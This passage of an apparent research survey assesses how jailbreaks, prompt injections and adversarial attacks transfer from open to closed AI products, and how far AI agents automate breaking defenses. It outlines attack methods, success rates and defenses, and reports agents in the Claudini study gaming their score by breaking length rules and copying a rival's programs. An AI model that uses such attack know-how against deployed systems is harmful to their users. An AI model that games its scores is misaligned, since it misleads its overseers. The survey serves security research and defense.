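The higher rates for Gemma fit the idea that related models share weaknesses, but the two studies used different attacks and the Gemini targets in the lower rows are older. The attacks from Qwen also worked better on two open models, succeeding 41% of the time on Llama and 44% on Gemma. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the most transferable attack had a similar average success rate on other models, about 43%.

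An attacker may not even need to optimize against a surrogate model. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes attacks that an open language model wrote directly, without access to any target, and reports that they also worked on ChatGPT-5.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into less common languages and scored the same kind of attack two ways. Searching the answers for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a stricter language-model judge gave 2.7%. They also sent each unaltered request to the models 100 times, and even under the stricter judge, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A transfer rate of 30% therefore means little without the rate for plain requests, measured with the same scoring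 method and number of attempts.

### From a public base to a private product

The clearest measurements concern products fine-tuned from a public model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight public chat models for five purposes, including mathematics and programming. The attacker had the base models' weights but could neither see nor query the fine-tuned versions.

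Researchers use "transfer" to mean two things. An attacker can reuse a finished prompt on a new target, which requires no access to that target. An attacker can also rerun the attack algorithm on the new target, which requires the target's weights if the method uses gradients. In Claudini, a 2026 project, an AI agent designed attack algorithms that transfer in the second sense.

Tan and colleagues tried GCG and AutoDAN, which gradually evolves a prompt by trial and error. They also developed their own attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the base model for unrelated tasks, records which jailbreaks still work on them, and learns to recognize those jailbreaks from the base model's internal activations. The attacker then uses what was learned to guide the search for new prompts. The averages below are calculated from their results for the eight base models.

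| Attack | Success on Llama2-7b products | Average over eight bases |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, run on the product's weights | 47.4% | 49.8% |
| GCG, finished prompts from the base | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| AutoDAN, run on the product's weights | 15.8% | 60.3% |
| AutoDAN, finished prompts from the base | 6.2% | 37.3% |
| Tan and colleagues' attack, finished prompts from the base | 69.6% | 75.9% |

GCG succeeded less than half as often when the attacker knew only the base model and not the private changes to its weights. The new attack, using only the base model, succeeded more often than GCG run on the product itself, for all eight base models. The white-box GCG result was therefore a poor estimate of the worst case for these products.

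Other kinds of fine-tuning offered limited protection. The new attack worked about as well on products made with the narrow-table method of fine-tuning, and on versions compressed to save memory. Extra training on human feedback lowered its success rate somewhat, for example from 83% to 70% on a DeepSeek model. When the attacker guessed the wrong base model, the rate usually fell but often stayed above 60%.

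Tan and colleagues also propose a defense. Before fine-tuning, the operator secretly reorders and rescales the model's weights without changing its answers. This cut the new attack's success rate on Llama2-7b products from 69.6% to 18.2%. The drop is surprisingly large, given that the altered base model gives the same answers as the public one, so other teams should repeat the test. Tan and colleagues accept that an attacker who obtained the protected weights might undo the change.

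The main limitation of this study is that its targets were research models with 7 to 13 billion weights, which the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. A commercial product may have had more safety training and usually has filters around it.

### Surrogates distilled from the target

If the target isn't built on a public model, an attacker can make a surrogate more like it through distillation, which means training the surrogate on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues tested this on three pairs of open models. For one pair, they trained Qwen-2.5 14B on the larger Gemma-2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both ready-made jailbreaks and new GCG attacks then transferred better to Gemma from the retrained Qwen than from the original.

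The attacker never sent the target a harmful request during training, so a provider that looks only for such requests would notice nothing. Companies that distill frontier models at scale may therefore be producing good surrogates as a by-product. However, Angell and colleagues tested no closed model, and distillation between models from the same family barely increased their similarity, perhaps because the models were already so similar.

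A copy doesn't automatically acquire the target's safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy trained on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. The copy gave harmful answers much more often than the original, and an automated jailbreak search succeeded in all 100 test cases. An attack that works on such a copy may fail on the original because the original still has its safeguards. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by including the surrogate's own refusals in its training.

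### Web pages that fool several agents

Prompt injections can also transfer. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker adds a pop-up that looks like an ordinary website notice but leads to a harmful download, a fake sign-in form or a request for permissions. Some agents saw only a screenshot of the page, while others also received a list of its buttons and fields.

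The attackers knew how each defense worked but didn't have its weights. They could test and revise each page up to ten times against an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers then tried the pages that had worked on this agent, without changes or further queries, on agents running on two other open models.

| Agent's model | Screenshot and page elements | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (source) | 96.6% | 98.3% |
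| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7% | 83.9% |

These are averages over 11 defenses for the first kind of agent and 10 for the second. They overstate the attacker's success because they leave out pages that had failed on Qwen. They also reflect a weakness that had little to do with tailoring the attack to a defense. The original pop-ups, not adapted to any defense, already fooled undefended Qwen agents about 90% of the time. On the new models, the transferred pages worked about as often without a defense as with one.

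The results for SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, are more informative because tailoring the pages made a real difference. Against the first kind of agent, the original pages succeeded 15.9% of the time and the adapted ones 80.6%. The adapted pages that had worked on Qwen succeeded 91.3% of the time on Gemma. Even if every page left out of this test had failed, the rate over all 180 pages would still be about 76%. Because SnapGuard doesn't examine the agent's reasoning, a page that gets past it will usually do so whichever model it protects. Changing the agent's model but keeping the same detector would therefore have helped very little.

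Zhang and colleagues showed that an attack can transfer between two products because they share a defense. They didn't test closed models, so their results don't establish how vulnerable agents running on Claude or GPT are to the same pages.

### When an open model counts as partial knowledge

An attacker who knows which public model a product was built on has nearly all of the weights the product started from. This attacker knows more than the grey-box attackers Biggio and Roli describe. Someone who uses Qwen to attack Claude knows much less about the target.

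We can estimate how much the open model helps an attacker by comparing success rates with and without it. For the image jailbreaks on GPT-5, the difference was 2 percentage points. Against Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned products, translating the requests, which requires no surrogate, succeeded 17.1% of the time on average. Finished GCG prompts from the base model did about 5 points better than translation, and the new attack did about 59 points better. The measured benefit of the same knowledge can therefore depend heavily on the attack method.

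On this evidence, operators should assume that outside attackers have partial knowledge of their product if it is built on a public model, and probably also if the same company has published a close relative of the model. They should assume the same if the product relies on a detector that attackers can practice against elsewhere, or if it makes decisions based on images that strangers supply. An open model is a less reliable starting point for attackers trying to get past the refusals of a closed chatbot with no close public relative.

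That start can still help an attacker who can try more than once. However, attacks built on the same surrogate probably tend to fail together, and the provider can see every failed attempt.

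## Can AI agents break defenses on their own?

An attacker who has a model's weights, or a good stand-in, still has to build an attack that fits the target's defense. Experts used to do this by hand. AI agents can now do much of it once a person has chosen the target and supplied a way to measure success. In 2025, several agents together broke more than a third of a large collection of real image defenses. In 2026, agents wrote search programs that outperformed 33 published methods on open-weight models. Agents have had far less success against defenses that restrict what a product can do regardless of what it reads.

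### An expert with a language model as programmer

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code for an attack on an image defense just published at a leading security conference.

AI-Guardian uses a secret to protect an image classifier. Its designers trained the classifier to answer correctly on ordinary images but to give a scrambled answer (say, "7" for every 3) when a certain pattern covers part of the image. The server adds the pattern to each image it receives and unscrambles the answer. An attacker can study the public classifier, but changes that fool it on plain images should fail once the server adds the pattern. The designers claimed 98% robustness and argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secret.

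Carlini's attack recovered the secret using queries and the public classifier. It first changed one pixel at a time to find which pixels the pattern covers, since changing those does not affect the server's answer. This takes 785 queries for a 28 × 28 pixel image. It then used the public classifier to work out how the labels were scrambled, since an image of each digit is unusually easy to push toward that digit's scrambled label. Finally, a gradient search found the pattern that reproduced the server's answers. Each step worked perfectly on 100 test models, and robustness fell to 8%. An attacker can therefore learn the details of a defense without a leak or theft if the company's server returns detailed scores.

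GPT-4 wrote the programs from Carlini's instructions, sometimes from vague ones and faster than he could have. When it made mistakes, he explained the problem or fixed the bug himself when that was quicker. But Carlini had devised the attack and picked a defense he expected to fail. Its designers had reported that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time, which is hard to believe of any working classifier.

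Carlini also says that breaking a published defense typically takes a few hours and no new technical ideas. If so, an agent might be able to break one without human help.

### A test with 75 image defenses

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents can break defenses without an expert directing each attack. They searched 612,495 research papers for defenses against adversarial examples and narrowed them to 211 with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one version. They added 24 more implementations from a Google self-study course that rewrites known defenses to be as simple as possible.

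For each defense, the agent receives the code, an example of how to run it, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. It must return altered images that stay within the bound. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent has no limit on attempts or time.

General-purpose coding agents, which other researchers had built for other tests, did not break a single defense. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent for this task, with tools for reading files and running code, and divided the work into the stages that a human expert would follow:

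1. Run the model. The agent writes a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each category.
2. Make it differentiable. The agent replaces or approximates any part of the defense that blocks the gradient.
3. Take one gradient step, to check that the gradient leads toward wrong answers.
4. Take many steps, using projected gradient descent.

The table shows how many of the 51 real defenses were left after each stage.

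| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One gradient step | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Many steps (defense broken) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Sonnet 3.7 did best, breaking 11 defenses, or about 21%. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. Many defenses process the image with ordinary but complicated code that is hard to turn into a single function. For some defenses that use randomness, the agent had a correct function but did not realize it because the outputs never matched exactly.

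The later failures had more to do with attack skill. In nine defenses, the agent could not replace a step that had no usable gradient. Another nine had a gradient, but following it did not produce a working attack. In one case, the agent itself had invented a gradient that only added up the pixels. The last two defenses had obfuscated gradients, the problem that Athalye and colleagues explained in 2018, and the agent never got around them.

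OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they act, broke fewer defenses than the simpler models. Sonnet 3.5 also did worse when o3-mini advised it after every five actions. The researchers suspect that reasoning models need a differently designed agent, so these results may reflect the agent's design more than the models' abilities.

### Low cost and trouble with old code

Attacking one defense cost from $0.51 with Sonnet 3.5 to $3.74 with o1, on average. One computer with a modest graphics processor (GPU) needed 24 to 56 hours for all 75 defenses, or 19 to 45 minutes each. Each success cost more because most attempts failed. At these averages, attacking all 51 real defenses with Sonnet 3.5 would have cost about $26, or roughly $4 for each of the 6 it broke. The figure for o1 is about $64 per broken defense, and both are much less than a few hours of an expert's time would cost.

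No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning software. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. All 16 appear to belong to the real set. If they do, Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the other 35 defenses in that set, or 31%. Old code does not make a defense stronger, though, so it is not reliable protection. The obstacle would disappear as soon as an agent learned the older version or a person translated the code.

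### Better results within months

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the study at the ICML conference in July 2025. They added Anthropic's Opus 4 and counted how many defenses at least one of the agents had broken.

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
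| All agents combined | 87% | 37% |

(The figure for Sonnet 3.5 on real defenses is slightly uncertain. The March version has 6 of 51 in its main table but 9 of 51 in a caption.)

The combined result matters most for an attacker, who can run every agent and needs only one to succeed. Together, the agents broke about 19 of the 51 real defenses, compared with about 15 for Opus 4, the strongest agent, alone. Running the weaker agents as well cost a few dollars more per defense.

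Models' results on the teaching versions were a poor predictor of their results on real code. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the teaching versions but better on the real defenses. A company that judges the danger from the teaching versions could overestimate or underestimate it.

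Nobody appears to have published a run with a model from 2026. The project's web page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. The best published figure, 37%, is therefore more than a year old, and current agents could probably do considerably better because they have become good at the kind of work that earlier ones failed at. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 cases under a two-hour limit, though with standard protections switched off.

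Some of the defenses in AutoAdvExBench have published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this helped by giving the agent the relevant attack paper. Its success rate hardly changed, so memory explains little of the 2025 results. A stronger model might make better use of what it remembers, which would make a high score from a 2026 model harder to interpret. But whether an agent remembers an attack only matters for predicting how it would do against new defenses, because an attacker facing a known defense gains just as much from an agent that remembers the solution.

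Academic code is messier and less documented than the code in products, which makes it harder for an agent to work with, but it is also much shorter than a commercial program of several hundred thousand lines. The researchers do not say which effect is larger. They caution that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a success in the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken.

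### Agents that invent the search method

The agents in AutoAdvExBench had to adapt a known attack to each defense. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked agents to improve the attack method itself. The agents wrote programs, similar to greedy coordinate gradient search, that search for jailbreaks and injections, rather than writing these attacks directly.

All these programs look for a short string *x* that makes a model produce an output *t* that the attacker has chosen. They try to lower the following loss:

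*L(x) = −Σ log p( tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ )*

Here *tᵢ* is the output's *i*-th token, and *p* is the probability the model gives it after reading the input with *x* and the earlier tokens. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the chosen output. Because a computer can calculate the loss as a single number, an agent can tell at once whether a new program is better than the last.

The researchers gave the agents a library of 33 published methods from 2019 to 2026, with their code and scores. The agent then repeated a loop:

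1. Read the existing methods and their results.
2. Write a new search program.
3. Run it on a computing cluster, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations.
4. Examine the result and decide what to try next.

Each new program went into the library, so the agent could build on its earlier work. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6 through the $200 subscription to Claude Code, and each run used five data-center GPUs. The fixed budget prevented a program from winning just because it ran longer.

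One experiment targeted OpenAI's safeguard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The attack had to make the model judge a harmful message to be safe. The agent developed its attack programs on a single harmful request, with 10¹⁵ operations per attack. The researchers then tested the programs on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as many operations per attack. The best published method succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests (47.5%). The agent's best programs from two separate 100-round runs succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

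The two runs arrived at quite different programs, so the improvement probably was not luck. Its size is less certain. The researchers chose the best program from each run by its success on the same 40 requests, which favors a run with many programs to choose from. The older methods also seem to have kept their original settings in this test, while the agent had tuned its own. (An appendix gives 40% instead of 75% for the first run, probably a leftover from an earlier version of the paper.)

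### From random tokens to a hardened model

In another experiment, which made a fairer comparison, the agent had to force three small open models to output ten random tokens. Such tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search helps. The researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a standard program that tunes settings automatically. Optuna had 100 trials for each of the 25 best published methods, 2,500 in all. The agent beat the best of these results with its sixth program, and by its 82nd it had reached a loss ten times lower. Unlike Optuna's, the agent's later gains also carried over to new targets.

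The researchers then used the agent's programs, without further development, against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model hardened against prompt injection. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. The attack had to make the model print one harmless word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best programs succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method, tuned with Optuna, succeeded in 82%.

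This result makes gradient attacks on text look more effective than they did before. The white-box attack in *Heads of Security* succeeded against the same model in only 30% of cases, with five times the compute. But the two success rates are not directly comparable, because *Heads of Security* required the model to issue a correct command to a tool, which is harder than printing one word.

The 100% figure also overstates what an attacker could do through an email or web page. The programs chose tokens directly, and the researchers fed them to the model. A real attacker has to supply text, which the model's software may split into different tokens, and some of the strings would then stop working. The researchers did not measure how many would fail.

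### An open-weight agent does as well

The researchers repeated the random-token experiment with other agents. The table shows the average loss on new targets for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models.

| Search program from | Loss on new targets | Agent's subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | $200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | $100 |
| Best published method, tuned by Optuna | 2.45 | – |
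| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | $20 |
| Best published method, original settings | 4.02 | – |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude, and its best program also succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B. An attacker whom Anthropic bans from Claude could use Kimi instead. GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, was much weaker. The GPUs also cost more than the subscription for anyone who doesn't already have access to them.

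Kimi and Claude had independently settled on the same combination of two published methods, with different settings. The researchers say this was typical of the agents, which mostly recombined known ideas and adjusted their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways of escaping when a search got stuck. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm, but they regard the results as a lower limit on what agents can do, because their loop made the agent run a whole attack to test an idea, whereas a human researcher would test smaller pieces first.

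The agents also depended on the library. When they started with only greedy coordinate gradient search and internet access, Claude's best loss on the training targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Claude's result was still better than the 3.78 of the best published method with its original settings. Claude had found a useful paper online and downloaded a small model to speed up its search. This dependence is only a weak obstacle for attackers, because the researchers have published the library and the programs the agents wrote.

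### When agents game the score

An agent that sees only a score may raise it without improving the attack. Late in one run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to get around the rules. It made the string longer than allowed, looked for lucky random starting points, and started each search from the previous solution. These tricks cut the loss on the training request almost to zero but did not help on new requests.

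Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-token experiment. The string could be longer than the output, so the program could start with a string that already contained the output. This gave a very low loss, even on new targets, but the program did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned published method. The researchers told the agent to stop using the trick. In another run, an agent noticed that a rival was using the same GPUs, looked at the rival's programs and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

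So people still had to watch the agents, even though the loop could run without them. An attacker who tests against the real target has less need to watch, because a stolen password or a payment is hard to fake. An attacker who practices on a surrogate still has to watch the agents, as the researchers did.

The researchers see little risk of serious misuse, partly because their methods need the target's gradients. This requirement limits attacks on closed models, since attack strings built on one model often fail on another. But it does not protect the two open-weight models in the study or products that rely on them.

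### Attacks on agents without the weights

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates prompt injection for an attacker who has neither the weights nor any knowledge of the defense. The attacker can plant text in something the victim's agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and can count successes, for instance by watching for payments to an account. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro in most tests, reads a ranking of earlier attempts, proposes reasons why some worked and others failed, and writes a new text. AutoDojo tries this text on several user requests and adds the result to the ranking. It starts from known injections and stops after six rounds.

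The attacker only has to choose a goal, but the researchers supplied some expertise. Their instructions to the model describe the common families of defense and several styles of injection, all from public research.

They tested ten defenses on 389 AgentDojo cases covering banking, workplace messages and travel. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's standard injection.

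| Defense | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (a model that removes instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (plans the agent's actions in advance) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looks for sentences that sound like instructions. In one case, AutoDojo got past it by writing the injection as ordinary billing information, and the agent paid the attacker. This works best when the user leaves the choice of action to the document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, attacks on such requests succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything. But the 54% comes from only 24 cases, and one of the six task collections didn't show this pattern.

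An attacker does not need the best closed model for this. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 28.0% with Gemini and 26.2% with the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-Flash. More rounds helped only a little, raising the rate from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. Given the same number of trials, AutoDojo also beat four earlier automated attacks on nearly every defense. One of them, the reinforcement-learning attack by Yin and colleagues, improved considerably with its full training but still trailed AutoDojo on most defenses.

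However, GPT-4o-mini is an old model that is easily fooled. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, AutoDojo got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues beat the same detector 71% of the time on the larger Gemini-2.5 Pro. Their search could use hundreds of queries per case and had access to the detector's confidence scores, while AutoDojo had six rounds to find one text that would work for several requests. Differences between the models and set-ups may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that an automated attack limited to a few rounds still falls well short of the worst case.

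AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues told it why each attempt had failed and showed it PIGuard's scores. The model concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote texts that the victim's agent ignored. In the MELON test, by contrast, knowledge of the defense had helped the search attack. An attack has to both evade the detector and get the agent to follow it, and this model was not good enough at balancing those aims to benefit from the extra information.

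Other results suggest that automated injection does not work everywhere. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defense, tested an attack called AutoDojo on agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found little improvement over AgentDojo's original attacks. It warns against generalizing from one model, and it credits AutoDojo to different authors, so this may be a different method with the same name. In *AgentDyn* (2026), injections adapted by hand succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5-mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. But the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini with no defense, though on different tasks. The low figures in *AgentDyn* may therefore reflect weak attacks more than strong models, and *AgentDyn* also concludes that attacks currently lag behind defenses.

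### The defenses that held

AutoDojo had little success against defenses that limit the agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text:

- CaMeL uses one model to write a program from the user's request alone. Another model reads outside text but cannot use tools. Before each action, fixed rules check where the information for it came from.
- ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from outside text and not from the user.
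- Progent turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions and enforces it with fixed rules. AutoDojo succeeded 7.7% of the time against it on GPT-4o-mini.

DRIFT was only partly effective. It also restricts actions, but it relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. AutoDojo more than doubled the fixed attack's success rate against DRIFT on every model in the AgentDojo tests, although the rates stayed below 10%. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from, so rewording an injection does not help the attacker as long as their rules are correct.

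This partly fills the gap left by Nasr and colleagues, who had not tested agents that plan before they read. But the test was mild, because the attacker had six rounds and knew nothing about the defense. Ma and colleagues also describe their success rates against Progent and DRIFT as lower limits, because they developed those attacks with a different helper model from the one in the final test. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense might find a flaw in its rules.

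The defenses also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. With no attack under way, DRIFT lowered the share completed by an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL caused the largest drop of any defense on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, but on a second set of more open-ended tasks, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7%, compared with 37% to 47% without a defense. ROPE was the only effective defense that avoided a large drop on those tasks. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be valuable.

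### Automated attacks on commercial coding agents

In *Agent Hacks Agent*, Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026) aimed an automated attacker at Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in isolated test environments. Many automated attackers keep only the attack texts that worked, and these may stop working after the next update. Mao and colleagues wanted a record of why the attacks worked.

Before it attacks, their system must state a theory of what condition should make the product do something unsafe, and what result would prove that theory wrong. Then it writes an attack, runs it, and compares the product's behavior with the prediction. A theory enters the permanent collection only if it holds up in repeated trials. Another component checks the run from time to time for signs that the attacker is gaming the score.

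The researchers then froze the collection and used it on new cases, with one attempt per case and no further search. Across both products, three sets of tasks and three underlying models, it succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than the best frozen collection from another automated method. This figure compares the two collections and does not measure how often the products fail. One weakness that appeared almost everywhere was that the products tended to accept a claim that someone had already authorized an action.

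Without the stated predictions, the memory of earlier trials or the check for gaming, the system still seemed to find many successful attacks, but it did worse on new cases or found fewer distinct weaknesses. As in *Claudini*, a high score during the search was poor evidence that an attack was useful.

A collection of this kind could help an attacker stay unnoticed, because an attacker who already knows a common weakness can succeed without a long series of failed attempts for the provider to detect. The developer can use the same collection after each update to check whether a fix has removed the weakness or only blocked one wording of the attack.

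## Does automation put tailored attacks within reach of unskilled attackers?

No controlled study appears to have tested whether AI help lets novices break defended machine learning systems. Related experiments suggest that such help can work when an expert has already built the attack into a largely automatic tool. Using such a tool takes much less skill than building one.

### Faster experts and more capable novices

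AI could make experts faster, or it could let novices do what only experts could do before. These effects change different parts of the worst-case formula. Giving novices the ability raises the skilled fraction of attackers, while speeding up experts leaves that fraction unchanged but raises their share of attempts. Suppose experts make 1 in 100 attempts on a system, and an agent lets each of them make ten times as many while novices' skill and number of attempts stay the same. The experts' share of attempts rises to about 9%.

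Researchers could measure how much AI speeds up experts by having them attack similar defenses, assigning AI help at random and comparing the times. Carlini's report that GPT-4 sometimes wrote attack code faster than he could have is much weaker evidence, since it is one expert's account of one attack.

A test of novices would need people with no training in machine learning security, half of them given AI and half given only internet search. All of them should attack the same new defense, so that nobody can copy a published attack. The researchers would also need to test experts without AI and the AI without a person. Testing the AI alone matters because a novice may add nothing to its attack, or may even hinder it.

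### What studies of novices have found

The closest controlled study of attacks on AI models is *Don't Listen To Me* (2024). It recruited 92 people, half with little knowledge of jailbreaking and half with more, and had them write jailbreak prompts, in some cases with ChatGPT's help. But writing a prompt for a chatbot is much simpler than designing an attack on a separate defense, and ChatGPT at that time could help with writing but couldn't run experiments as an agent.

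Studies of ordinary hacking have come closer to the right design. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on one hacking exercise with a search engine, then an hour on another with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the non-experts did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison. The model is also now more than two years old.

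A more recent experiment in biology found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet, on computer-based tasks lasting up to 13 hours. The novices with models did significantly better on nearly all tasks and beat experts on several, but the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

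In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. Novices tended to write vague prompts and to repeat a question until they got an answer they liked. Some people with little hacking knowledge still earned competitive scores. Most of them had experience using AI for such problems, and a few used the assistant to learn what they were missing. Everyone had the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

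Tang and colleagues also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, testing each with three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. It outperformed most human teams because no human had to write its prompts as it worked. If someone else has built a good agent, a novice might therefore do best by starting it and leaving it alone.

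In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single beginner, a computer science student who used an agent on hacking exercises for almost a year. They concluded that the agent made starting easier by giving her structure and an overview. But the student was one of the two authors and had about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems, so the study provides little evidence about people without a technical background.

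### Reasoning models that talk other models into answering

The best-known claim that AI brings attacks within reach of non-experts comes from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They used four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacking model received a harmful goal and general instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with no further human help. With 70 goals, this came to 25,200 messages. Three language models rated the replies from 0 to 5, and only detailed instructions that a layperson could follow earned a 5.

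The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one attacker got a top-rated reply from at least one target. A goal also counts toward an individual attacker's rate if that attacker succeeded against any of the nine targets.

| Attacking model | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |

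An attacker usually has a particular target model in mind, and success varied widely between models. With all four attackers combined, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated reply for 90% of the goals, GPT-4o for 61.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.9%.

Two control experiments suggest that the conversations made the difference. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave top-rated replies to only about 4% of them. When DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, acted as the attacker with the same instructions, only 4 of 900 replies earned the top rating. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential, but one model is weak evidence for that. Reasoning clearly isn't sufficient either, because Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, often revealed its tactics or lost track of its role as the attacker.

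No novice took part in the experiment. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive pretesting and included advice on persuasion and on how to respond to refusals. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to succeed. The preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), claimed that the attack "demands no technical expertise". The journal version drops that sentence, though its abstract still calls the activity "accessible to non-experts". That is plausible for someone who already has the instructions, which the researchers withheld. Anyone else would have to develop their own or find them elsewhere.

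Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defense in which every incoming message came with a fixed reminder to refuse. With the reminder in place, only 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages got a top-rated reply. But the researchers didn't adapt the attack to the reminder, so the result shows only that an attack designed for undefended models stopped working. The study is stronger evidence that jailbreaking can be automated than that tailoring can.

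Choosing among known jailbreaks is easier to automate than writing new ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a program that tries different jailbreaks and gradually favors those that work, while a language model supplies variations of the request. According to the paper, the program finds a nearly optimal jailbreak without prior knowledge or many trials. The attacker in these tests was an algorithm, so how well real beginners would do remains untested.

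### How much depends on the attacker's model

If the model writes the attack, its success should depend on how capable that model is compared with its target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used four published methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks against another, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

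They found that success followed an S-shaped curve. For an attacker with exam score *a* and a target with exam score *t*, both between 0 and 1, the gap in capability is:

*δ = logit(a) − logit(t)*, where *logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )*

The median curve across the targets then predicts the success rate *s*:

*logit(s) = 1.73 δ − 0.79*

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. The table shows the formula's results for this attacker and for a hypothetical model that scores 85%.

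| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 85% | 62% | 80% |

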